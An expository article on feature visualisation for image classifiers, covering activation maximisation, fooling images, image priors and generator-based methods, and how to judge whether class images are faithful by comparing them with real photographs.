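# Judging whether a classifier's feature visualisations are faithful by comparing generated and real images of a class

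## Class images and how they are made

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a network, generates an image that makes that part respond strongly, and inspects the image for clues to what the network has learned. If that part is the output for a category, such as "bell pepper", the result is a class image. It may show the shapes, colours and surroundings the network uses to recognise the category, but it may also show artefacts of the generation method, which can look just as convincing. Comparing class images with real photographs of the same category is one way to tell the two apart.

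### Classifiers and class units

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. The image enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network transforms these numbers in a series of layers, each of which computes a fresh set of numbers, called activations, from the set before it. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, later ones to parts of objects and whole objects. The last layer contains one unit for each class, the class unit, and the raw value of that unit is the logit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe logits as the evidence for each class. A formula called the softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

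P(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here x is the image, c is the class, and the sum runs over all classes j. Training adjusts the network's weights until the correct class usually gets the highest probability.

Most research on class images uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its 2012 version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Many early class images came from CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier that closely follows the AlexNet design.

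### Activation maximisation

The basic recipe dates from 2009, when Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed it under the name activation maximisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, describe it in roughly these steps:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the classifier and read off the score of the chosen class unit.
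3. Work backwards through the network to compute, for every pixel, how the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. This set of numbers is the gradient.
4. Nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the score, then return to step 2.

With s(x) for the score and ε for a small step size, each round performs the update

x ← x + ε · ∂s(x)/∂x

The search uses the same method as training a network, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. It stops once the score passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 steps.

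The resulting image depends on whether s is the logit or the probability. A class can reach a high probability because its own logit is large or because all the others are small, so a search on the probability can succeed by suppressing the other classes. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits, perhaps for this reason, though they allow that the softmax may just be harder to optimise. But an image that drives up the "hartebeest" logit will probably drive up "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and it may then miss what sets the class apart. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, use the logarithm of the probability instead. This takes rival classes into account and, unlike the plain probability, has a gradient that doesn't vanish when the probability is close to zero.

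### Fooling images

In this plain form, activation maximisation is very effective at raising the score, but people can recognise almost nothing in the images it produces. The survey gives the example of an image made for CaffeNet's bell pepper unit. The classifier labels it "bell pepper", but to people it looks like fine-grained noise.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, called such pictures fooling images and showed that they are easy to make. Gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added, produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which uses no gradients. It mutates images at random and keeps the highest-scoring one for each class. With an encoding that favours regular patterns, the median confidence across the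 1,000 classes reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real images.

These images do contain some features of their classes. The evolved "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat one motif. Deleting some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly, so the repetition was contributing to the score. The search rewards features that distinguish a class from the other 999, but it does not reward arranging those features into an object.

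Their leading explanation is geometric. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and in a space with one dimension per pixel value, the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the area that photographs of that class occupy. The classifier's confidence can be extremely high deep inside that region, far from any photograph. Olah and colleagues also point to the network's design. Layers that shrink the grid by skipping or merging positions leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and the search copies these into the image. They add that nobody fully understands the effect.

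Retraining a classifier to recognise fooling images helps only partly. Nguyen and colleagues gave the ImageNet classifier a 1,001st class of 9,000 fooling images, retrained it and ran the evolution again. Median confidence fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn with the same encoding into the fooling class, so it had at least partly learned the style of the encoding. With a small classifier of handwritten digits, fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference. The researchers suggested that a model of how probable an image is could discount such pictures. An image prior applies that idea during the search.

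### Hand-made priors

An image prior is anything that pushes the search towards natural-looking images. The simplest is a penalty R(x) that measures something photographs contain little of. The search then maximises s(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the penalty's weight. A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both also weaken genuine edges, which are abrupt changes too. With jitter, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, which favours patterns that still excite the unit after moving a few pixels.

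Olah and colleagues also made the search adjust an image's Fourier representation instead of its pixels. This representation describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that set the overall light and dark to fine ones that carry fine texture. They rescaled the waves so that every frequency had equal energy, and removed the usual correlations between colours. They ran the search for 2,560 steps, and at each step they jittered the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and jittered it again by up to 8 pixels.

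That recipe worked well on GoogLeNet, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that it fails on modern networks, no matter how many transformations are added. They averaged the class images of a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. The fine waves carried far more energy than in ImageNet photographs.

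Their remedy, MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude (how strong it is) at its average over ImageNet and adjusts only its phase (where its crests fall). The researchers base this choice on experiments suggesting that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of quantities to optimise and removes the need for λ. A run takes 256 steps and keeps only two transformations, a random crop of about a quarter of the image and a little added noise. MACO also sums the gradients over the run and uses the total to fade out regions that mattered little.

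### A trained generator as the prior

Hand-designed penalties mostly control the texture of the generated image. Bell pepper images from that period often show several scattered fragments of pepper, and the survey by Nguyen and colleagues leaves two explanations open. The classifier may have learned only local details such as shiny green skin, or the search may be unable to produce a whole pepper because it changes each pixel separately.

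*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM), which uses a second network, a generator, to produce the images. The generator G turns a code y, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. It had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations they cause in the sixth layer of CaffeNet. Training rewarded it for matching the original's pixels, for matching the original's activations in a comparison network, and for producing images that a further network couldn't distinguish from real ones.

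To make a class image, the program then searches for the code that maximises

h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where h is the response of the class unit, ‖y‖ the length of the code, and λ = 0.005. The gradient runs back from the class unit through the image and the generator to the code, and only the code changes. The program also keeps each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations, a range it works out from real validation images.

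The results had more natural colours and more coherent objects than those of any earlier method. However, the researchers chose λ, the step size and the number of steps that gave the best-looking images, which matters when interpreting them. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognisable it was. Using codes from convolutional layers, where each number affects only a small patch of the image, brought back the repeated fragments.

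### Sampling

DGN-AM tends to draw much the same picture each time. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it gives close-ups of one plant on a green background from almost any starting code, while the ImageNet photographs vary far more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues responded with Plug and Play Generative Networks, which replace the climb to a single best image with a walk among probable ones. Each step follows the rule

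x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log P(c | x)/∂x + noise of size ε₃

The ε₁ term makes the image more typical of images in general. The ε₂ term raises the classifier's confidence that the image belongs to class c. The noise adds random changes so that the walk visits different images. Fooling images correspond to the setting (0, 1, 0), which has no prior and no noise. The 2019 survey swaps the labels ε₁ and ε₂.

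There is no known formula for p(x), the probability of a photograph, but the rule uses only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove added noise, provides an estimate of this gradient, which is its output minus its input, all divided by the variance of the noise. Applying the rule to pixels worked badly, so the researchers applied it to the codes of a generator like the one in DGN-AM, and added a learned prior over the codes. Their best version set ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ to 10⁻⁵, 1 and 10⁻¹⁷. The last setting adds almost no noise, so the method was closer to gradient ascent in practice than the theory suggests. Even so, with the learned prior it moved between different images much faster than DGN-AM did. A larger ε₁ pushed the results towards generic images that belonged to no particular class.

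### What researchers use now

The methods of 2016 now matter mainly for their ideas and experiments. The Fourier search of 2017 is still in everyday use. Zhu and Cangelosi apply it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it to features inside a network that analyses pictures of patients' neurons. MACO is now the usual point of comparison. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) call it the generally accepted state of the art, but propose matching the activation statistics of real images instead. In medicine, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) produces class images for a classifier of tissue and cancer types, and warns against taking them as faithful reconstructions of how the network decides.

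Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, have largely replaced other generators. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until Stable Diffusion produces an image that activates the class unit. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) combines a diffusion model with an autoencoder and avoids a separate search for every image.

### One formula for all of them

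These methods look quite different, but a single formula covers them, exactly in some cases and loosely in others:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the prior, s(x) is the classifier's score for the class, β ≥ 0 is the weight of the score, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A class image is either a draw from q or the peak of q, the image where q is highest.

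*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by requiring q to depart least from p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all distributions of images whose average score reaches some target. The solution is p tilted by exp(βs), with β fixed by the target. The paper deals with features inside a network, but the algebra is the same for a class unit. When β = 0, q is the prior, and as β grows, high-scoring images dominate.

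Taking logarithms gives log q(x) = log p(x) + β s(x) − log Z. The gradient of the first two terms is the Plug and Play rule without its noise. If s is log P(c | x) and β is 1, then q is, by Bayes' rule, the distribution of images of class c that the prior and the classifier jointly imply. The other methods differ in what they put in the place of p:

| Method | What the search changes | What acts as p | Peak or draw |
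|---|---|---|---|
| Plain activation maximisation | Pixels | All images equally likely | Peak |
| Penalty R(x) | Pixels | exp(−λR(x)) | Peak |
| MACO | Phases | Only images with average ImageNet magnitudes | Peak |
| DGN-AM | Code | Only images the generator can draw, with short codes favoured | Peak |
| Plug and Play | Code | The generator and a learned prior over codes | Draw, approximately |

Some tricks are harder to assign to s or p. Jitter alters s more than p, because it replaces the score of one image with the average score of many shifted copies. Fourier rescaling changes neither, but it alters the path of the search and so, possibly, which local peak the search ends on. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. When interpreting an image, it seems safest to group such effects with p, because they come from the procedure and not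 the classifier.

The peak of a distribution can look very different from a draw. If p describes independent random noise around mid-grey at every pixel, the most probable single image is a flat grey square, but almost no draw looks like one. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that class images at the peak of q can excite a unit very strongly and still be unlike anything typical.

The prior also trades off against the score. When Fel and colleagues removed the crop and the noise from MACO on one vision transformer, the logit rose from about 5 to about 12, but the images moved further from real ones. Every method makes some trade-off of this kind, and the finished image doesn't show what it was. Olah and colleagues warn that, with trained priors in particular, it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

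A class image for "lawn mower" might contain grass. Adding the grass changes log q by the change in log p plus β times the change in s. The grass may be there because the classifier uses it as evidence for a lawn mower, which raises s, or because the generator's training images rarely showed a machine of that shape on anything else, which raises log p. The picture would look the same either way, so it can't show how much of the change in log q came from each term.

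## What it means for a class image to be faithful

A class image is faithful to the degree that what it shows is there because of what the classifier learned. For the lawn mower image with grass in it, we could test this by generating a second image with the same prior and search settings, but with a classifier that behaves identically except that it ignores grass. The original classifier was responsible for the grass if it disappears from the second image, while the prior supplied it if it stays. Nobody can build that second classifier exactly, so researchers have to estimate the result by other means.

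On this definition, each detail of an image can be faithful or not, so the mower's handle might be faithful even if the grass isn't. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, since the grass might only become sparser. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree for language-processing models. Every explanation simplifies the network it explains, so a critic can always find some input where the two disagree, and every method would fail a yes-or-no standard. They think it is more useful to measure how faithful a method is for a particular network and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

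Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, give a mathematical definition. Their subject is counterfactual explanations, which are inputs altered until a classifier changes its answer. They count such an input as plausible if it is a draw from p(x | c), the distribution of real examples of class c. It is faithful if it is a draw from p_θ(x | c), the distribution that the classifier's own weights θ imply. They build the second distribution from the logit:

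p_θ(x | c) ∝ exp(z_c(x))

This is the formula for q again, with the logit as the score, β = 1 and every image equally likely beforehand. An image that is perfectly faithful in this sense does not depend on any prior. For an ordinary classifier, it may well look like a fooling image, since nothing keeps the samples close to photographs. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) proposes a looser reading, in which a faithful image should correspond to two things the classifier learns, a way of describing images through its activations and a set of boundaries between classes.

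### Realism, recognisability and a high score

A class image can be realistic, meaning that it looks like a photograph, without being faithful. For example, UVCE uses a text-to-image diffusion model to edit images until a classifier's prediction changes. The results look real, but *Back to the Feature* (2025) points out that UVCE puts the name of the target class in the prompt. The diffusion model has its own representation of that class, so it can draw features that the classifier never learned.

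Realism and faithfulness can also conflict. Altmeyer and colleagues compared five methods on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They measured how far each method's images were from draws from p_θ (lower means more faithful) and from real digits (lower means more realistic). The most faithful method (0.243) was the least realistic (0.420), and the least faithful (0.248) was the most realistic (0.301). The faithfulness scores differ by only 0.005, so this is weak evidence of a conflict. In other experiments, more faithful images were also more realistic when the classifier had learned what real data look like.

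Recognisability is whether a person can tell which class an image belongs to. A cartoon can be recognisable without being realistic, and a sharp photograph of an obscure machine part can be the reverse. Recognisability comes apart from faithfulness because classifiers use patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

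1. They picked a random target class for each training image.
2. They changed the pixels very slightly, until a trained network put the image in the target class.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class, so that to a person most of the labels looked simply wrong.
4. They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0%. The tiny changes must therefore carry real information about the classes. A class image made of such patterns would be faithful even though it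 would mean nothing to a person.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the network well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Someone who finds a class image convincing has learned that it matches their own idea of the class. Looking at the image can still suggest a hypothesis about the classifier, but testing that hypothesis takes other evidence.

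A high score from the classifier doesn't show that an image is faithful. Altmeyer and colleagues used three methods to turn a handwritten nine into a seven. The first result was almost indistinguishable from the original nine. The second looked like a nine with the kind of stray marks that fool classifiers. The third, made with a trained generator, looked much more like a seven. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a seven, so we can't tell from its scores which image best reflected what it had learned. Nguyen and colleagues also found, using DGN-AM, that high-scoring images aren't always recognisable.

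Some high scores come from accidents of one network's weights. Crawford and colleagues call these accidents adversarial bugs. They altered photographs to make one network give a chosen wrong answer, without changing the answers of four other networks that differed from it only in their random starting weights. The attacked network gave the wrong answer 98% of the time. But after the researchers applied the mild flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, it returned to the right answer for 86% of the images. When they trained a new network on such images, with the wrong answers as labels, it scored 11.3% on real photographs, barely better than guessing.

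Whether a classifier has "learned" its own blind spots is partly a matter of definition. It seems more useful to say that it hasn't. Altmeyer and colleagues' verbal definition of faithfulness, as consistency with what the model has learned about the data, supports this view. Their formula doesn't, because exp(z_c(x)) increases with anything that raises the logit, including blind spots.

Blind spots may be a smaller problem for class images than for subtle attacks. Crawford and colleagues measured how far each alteration moved the average output of the other four networks, as a fraction of the typical gap between real images of the two classes. When each pixel value could change by at most 3/255 of its range, about 40% of successful attacks moved the other networks by less than a tenth of that gap. At 8/255, 0.2% did. Class images involve much larger changes, so the search may mostly find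 patterns that other networks share, but the experiments didn't include class images.

### Three questions a class image might answer

People look at class images for different reasons, and an image can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. At least three questions are worth keeping apart:

1. What excites the class unit most?
2. What does the classifier respond to in typical real images of the class?
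3. What does the classifier's decision depend on?

Activation maximisation is meant to answer the first question. If the bell pepper unit responds more strongly to a certain noisy texture than to anything else, then an image of that texture is the correct answer, however strange it looks. It would be a poor answer to the second question, because no photograph of a pepper looks like that. Such a gap between visualisations and photographs is normal. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualisations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do.

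Even among photographs, those that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor guide to the rest. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each hidden neuron of ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, to zero in turn and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its training loss on each validation image. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, the top tenth for 31%, and the top half for 77%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less to dog-like animals. An image generated to activate it as much as possible would presumably show snow and leave out the animals.

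Those results are for hidden neurons. A class unit detects a single class, so it is probably less mixed, but a class can still contain several kinds of image. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues give the example of a dog classifier, which should recognise both close-ups of faces and wider views of the body. They see showing this variety as a strength of real images, which can include examples that activate a unit strongly, moderately and hardly at all. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how networks represent concepts, cites an earlier argument for showing images from several levels of activation so that the extremes don't dominate.

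The second and third questions differ because a decision is a competition between classes. Under the softmax, the odds between two classes a and b depend only on the difference between their logits:

log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = z_a(x) − z_b(x)

Suppose dry grassland adds 2 to both the "hartebeest" logit and the "impala" logit. A hartebeest image with grassland in it would be a correct answer to the second question, since the unit responds to grassland and real hartebeest photographs often contain it. But removing the grassland would not change the odds between the two antelopes. Grassland would still help the classifier tell a hartebeest from a sofa, so the third question is complete only once the alternative classes are specified.

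Experiments on decisions can also be ambiguous. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that CIFAR-10 classifiers stay confident when 95% of an image is masked and people can't recognise anything in the remaining pixels. Those pixels are therefore enough for the decision, but the decision on the full image may not depend on them, because other small sets of pixels might also be enough.

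Comparing class images with real images mainly helps answer the second question. If the class image contains red stitching and so do real baseballs, stitching is a good candidate for a feature the classifier responds to. The comparison helps little with the first question, because photographs only give a lower bound on the highest possible score. Answering the third requires changing an image and checking whether the decision changes.

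In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies those causes. Nguyen and colleagues apply this idea to lawn mowers. A photograph of a mower on grass doesn't show whether the classifier's lawn mower unit uses the grass, but they think we can be more confident that it does if an image synthesised from scratch also contains grass. This inference is reasonable when the prior is weak, since little else would put grass there, but less so with a generator trained on photographs. Olah and colleagues describe a trade-off in which weak priors avoid misleading correlations but produce images less connected to real use, while strong priors do the opposite. The class images easiest to compare with photographs are therefore also the weakest evidence about causes.

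### Unreliable methods

Faithfulness is a property of an image or a detail in it, whereas Geirhos and colleagues define unreliability as a property of the method that made the image. Their paper defines unreliability both in prose and as a formula, and the two definitions describe different failures.

Write m(u) for the visualisation that a method m produces for unit u, and u ~ v when units u and v behave the same. In the prose version, a method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. In symbols, there are units u and v such that

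u ~ v, but m(u) ≠ m(v)

The formula in the paper has it the other way round. A method is unreliable if there are units u and v such that

m(u) = m(v), but not u ~ v

A method can fail either test while passing the other. A method that returns the same grey square for every unit passes the prose test, because it never gives different pictures for the same behaviour, but it fails the formula if any two units behave differently. A method that prints all the weights leading to a unit as a barcode passes the formula, because units that behave differently must have different weights and therefore get different barcodes. But it fails the prose test, because different weights can produce the same behaviour, so units that behave the same can get different barcodes.

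A class image can mislead if part of it has nothing to do with how the class unit treats photographs. Geirhos and colleagues worry about a company that wants to hide something from a regulator and controls the network but not the visualisation method. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a criterion that counts an interpretation method as unfaithful if it interprets two models differently although they make the same decisions. They note that this assumes models with the same decisions use the same reasoning. But two classifiers could agree on every test photograph and still rely on different features. Their class units could also respond most strongly to different images far from any photograph, and two different class images would then both correctly show what activates the unit most.

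The failure in the formula matters because the reader can't infer the unit's behaviour from the picture. One lawn mower unit might respond only when grass is present and another might respond with or without it, yet both could have the same class image of a mower on a lawn. Comparing that image with real photographs wouldn't help much, as most of those would show lawns too. Nearly every method fails in this way to some extent, because one picture can't show how a unit responds to all possible images. Geirhos and colleagues prove theorems about how severe this limit is.

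They have also altered GoogLeNet so that the visualisations of all its class units changed, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. If a unit still responds to feathers in photographs but now has the visualisation of a doughnut unit, its picture has changed although its behaviour has not. It also has the same picture as the doughnut unit, although the two behave differently. Both failures can therefore occur in real networks, at least when someone causes them deliberately. But because both definitions require only one bad pair of units, meeting them shows that a method offers no guarantee, not how often it misleads in an ordinary network.

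### High scores and closeness to natural images

Zhou and colleagues, who derived the formula for q, require a good explanation to concentrate on inputs with a high score and otherwise stay as close as possible to natural images. Their derivation expresses the first requirement as a target for the average score. They prefer this soft version to a hard one, which admits only images whose score reaches a threshold, because a small change in the threshold can greatly change which images qualify.

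Their names for the two demands are "faithfulness" and "interpretability". The first is really a high score, which, as with the three sevens, isn't enough to make an image faithful. Combining it with the second demand helps, because q then departs from p only where the departure raises the average score. If two images have the same score, their relative probability under q is the same as under p:

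q(x₁) / q(x₂) = p(x₁) / p(x₂) whenever s(x₁) = s(x₂)

The prior fills in whatever the classifier does not respond to. Suppose a classifier responds to mowers but not to grass, and nine in ten images of mowers under p contain grass. Then about nine in ten mower images drawn from q will also contain grass. Grass will be much more common in q than in p as a whole, even though it does not affect the classifier's output. An explanation can therefore fully meet both demands and still contain a lot of unfaithful detail.

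The demands also conflict. Zhou and colleagues tested the soft version on a two-dimensional toy problem. They measured the gap between q and p with the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. As they raised the target average score from 5 to 6 to 7, the distance grew from 0.15 to 0.31 to 0.51.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for wanting class images to be close to natural images. People can inspect natural images directly, and the network they study was built to represent them. They don't equate interpretability with realism, and they suggest a different reference for data that people can't read in raw form, such as waveforms. They also concede that a natural-image prior can favour plausible-looking pictures and miss non-natural evidence that the model uses.

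That concession could matter a great deal. Suppose β = 1, an odd texture raises the score by 5, and images with the texture are a million times rarer under p than otherwise identical images without it. The score multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148, so under q there is still only about one image with the texture for every 6,700 without it. A researcher looking at a few dozen draws would almost certainly not see the texture, even though the classifier responds to it strongly. Ilyas and colleagues argue more generally that priors on explanations hide features the network relies on. They conclude that as long as networks rely on patterns people can't see, no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that fixing this requires changing how the networks are trained.

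How serious this is depends on which of the three questions the image is meant to answer. A natural-image prior is clearly a handicap for the first, because the input that produces the strongest response may be far from any photograph. It is also a handicap for the third when we are interested in decisions on unusual or hostile inputs. For the second, the image should be close to natural images, because the question is about them.

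The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are not strictly a counterexample to this. They help to classify ordinary photographs, so they must be present in those photographs, and a perfect p would preserve them. In practice p is a smoothness penalty or a trained generator, and either may remove faint patterns that a classifier uses. Even if the patterns survived, people looking at the images wouldn't notice them.

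## Setting generated images beside real ones

The simplest comparison puts generated images of a class next to real ones, and a person looks for what the two sets share and where they differ. It is usually obvious which images are synthetic. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to separate ImageNet photographs from images at various stages of the 2017 Fourier search, and it was right 99.49% of the time. The differences that matter are in content, such as a part, colour, pose or background that appears in only one set.

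### Choosing the real images

ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs and 50 validation photographs of each class, and a comparison often shows only nine. The result can depend heavily on which nine. Four ways of choosing them suit different questions (z_c is the logit of class c):

| Real images | How to pick them | Question they help with |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | Highest z_c, usually among photographs of class c | Does the search find what the most exciting photographs contain? |
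| Random | At random from photographs labelled c | Do the class images cover the class as people label it? |
| Correctly classified | At random from photographs of c that the classifier gets right | Do they cover what the classifier can recognise? |
| High-scoring outsiders | Highest z_c among photographs of other classes | Which features raise the score without the object? |

Top-activating images are the natural comparison for activation maximisation, since both are found by seeking a high score. In the DGN-AM paper, Nguyen and colleagues set nine generated images for each unit beside the nine validation images that activate it most. Fooling images would fail this comparison, so passing it is some evidence of faithfulness. But the highest-scoring photographs may be unlike the rest of the class, and how extreme they are depends on the size of the pool. The top nine are 0.7% of a class's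 photographs if there are 1,300 in the training set, but 18% if there are 50 in the validation set, so the same generated image could match one set of nine and not the other.

Cadena (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, notes that the photographs that most activate a unit sometimes hint at what it responds to, but that their shared features can be difficult to identify. These top photographs can also be manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues cite work that changed which photographs most activated a network's units without changing its visualisations.

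Random photographs show the variety of the class, but the classifier misclassifies some of them. A CaffeNet that Nguyen and colleagues trained reached 79.5% accuracy on its training images and 57.4% on validation images. On average, such a network gets about two in nine random training photographs wrong, and four in nine validation photographs. A class image that looks nothing like the misclassified photographs could still be faithful, because the classifier may never have learned to recognise them.

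Geirhos and colleagues left misclassified photographs out of their comparison of activations because the class unit isn't selective for them. That is reasonable, but the filter can create agreement between the generated and real images. If a classifier recognises lawn mowers only when there is grass around them, it will misclassify mowers in garages and shops. The filter removes those photographs and leaves only ones with grass, which the generated image also shows. The grass then looks like an ordinary part of the class, because the photographs that would reveal the classifier's dependence on it have been removed.

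High-scoring photographs from other classes can expose this kind of dependence. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass but has a visualisation of realistic cows on grass. Photographs of cows would be consistent with that visualisation, but a high score for an empty pasture would show that the unit responds to grass. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues give a real example from a hidden unit of GoogLeNet. Its visualisation had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, rewarding differences between them. Some of the results had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, so fur texture seemed a better guess. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur, which a search limited to photographs of dogs would have missed.

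Images from other classes can mislead too. A photograph labelled "dog" may have a lawn mower in the background, and an image of one class can raise the logit of a similar class for good reasons.

A related check also compares the generated images with the top photographs of a similar-looking class. For four such pairs of classes, Nguyen and colleagues showed each unit's top four training photographs above its DGN-AM images, with the activation under every picture. Impalas had longer horns and yellower coats than hartebeests in both the real and the synthetic images, and bullfrogs often had darker, rougher skin than tree frogs. Matching these differences is better evidence than a general resemblance to an impala, which any antelope would have. Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both sets, so comparing them by eye can't show whether the class images are right. Maximising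 the softmax probability instead of the logit produced distinct patterns for the two elephants, but the researchers didn't publish those images and said interpreting them needed more work.

### The cardoon panels

In the Plug and Play paper, Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of real images matters. They present four panels for the cardoon unit of an ImageNet classifier:

- the nine training photographs that activate the unit most
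- images from DGN-AM
- random training photographs of cardoons
- images from Plug and Play

The DGN-AM images are the method's usual close-ups against a green background, and they differ only in details such as the angle or the number of flowers. The top nine photographs look much like them, so someone who saw only these two panels would conclude that DGN-AM depicts the class well. Compared with the random photographs, the DGN-AM images look narrow and repetitive. The Plug and Play images come closer to the variety of the random photographs, so they match the top nine less well.

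Both verdicts on DGN-AM are correct, because its images are a fair guide to what activates the cardoon unit most, at least among images that look like photographs, but a poor guide to the range of cardoons the unit responds to. The researchers treat the lack of variety as a defect because they wanted a generator that covers the whole class. Someone interested in the unit's peak response might prefer DGN-AM. The panels can't show why the images lack variety, since the search may keep ending at the same peak whatever the classifier has learned.

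In the supplement, the researchers repeat the four panels for other classes, including "fire engine", and report the same pattern. They acknowledge that Plug and Play images still fall well short of real photographs in quality and variety. They also judged the panels themselves, knowing which was which. The settings also affect how good a rival method looks. In another comparison, they ran DGN-AM as a long walk with a constant step size, and its images were slightly worse than those in the original DGN-AM paper, where the settings had been tuned for image quality.

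Cardoons and fire engines make DGN-AM look better than it typically is. The 120 randomly chosen class images in the original paper are more mixed in quality. Images for dog classes often show blobs of fur texture instead of an animal with four legs. In a separate test on hidden units, DGN-AM produced poor images of human and animal faces.

Generated images of a class can look good even when the classifier is poor at recognising that class. Nguyen and colleagues compared generated images for the 15 classes that CaffeNet classified most accurately and the 15 it classified least accurately, and the two sets looked equally good. They suggest that the low scores come from pairs of nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

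### Checking for copies

A generator trained on ImageNet might have memorised some of its photographs. Searching for a cardoon image would then amount to picking the memorised photograph that scores highest. The result would resemble the top-activating photographs however the classifier worked, because it would be one of them. Such a match would be worthless as evidence of faithfulness, since we could learn as much by sorting the dataset. DGN-AM clearly runs this risk, as its generator learned by reconstructing ImageNet photographs.

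To check for copying, Nguyen and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbour of each class image in a sample, meaning the training photograph of the same class at the smallest distance from it. They measured distance once from the pixels and once from the activations at each of CaffeNet's eight layers:

d₀(x, r) = ‖x − r‖

d_l(x, r) = ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(r)‖, for l = 1, …, 8

Here x is the class image, r is a real photograph, and φ_l(x) is the list of activations x produces at layer l. The bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each class image therefore has up to nine different nearest neighbours. The researchers placed these beside the class image and found no evidence of copying.

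Pixel distance alone is a weak test. If a generator reproduced a photograph but mirrored it or shifted it sideways, many pixels would change even though a person would see the same picture. An unrelated photograph with similar colours in similar places could then be closer to the generated image than the original is. Activations in deeper layers depend less on exact position, and Nguyen and colleagues consider them more informative because they capture more of what the image depicts. The last layer probably discards too much detail, since two quite different photographs of cardoons can produce similar logits.

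The paper describes searching within the class as a much harder test than searching the whole dataset. The test is harder to pass by eye because every candidate shows the same kind of object. But the search can't find anything the generator copied from a photograph of another class. Distances between whole images can also miss a collage that combines a flower from one photograph with a background from another.

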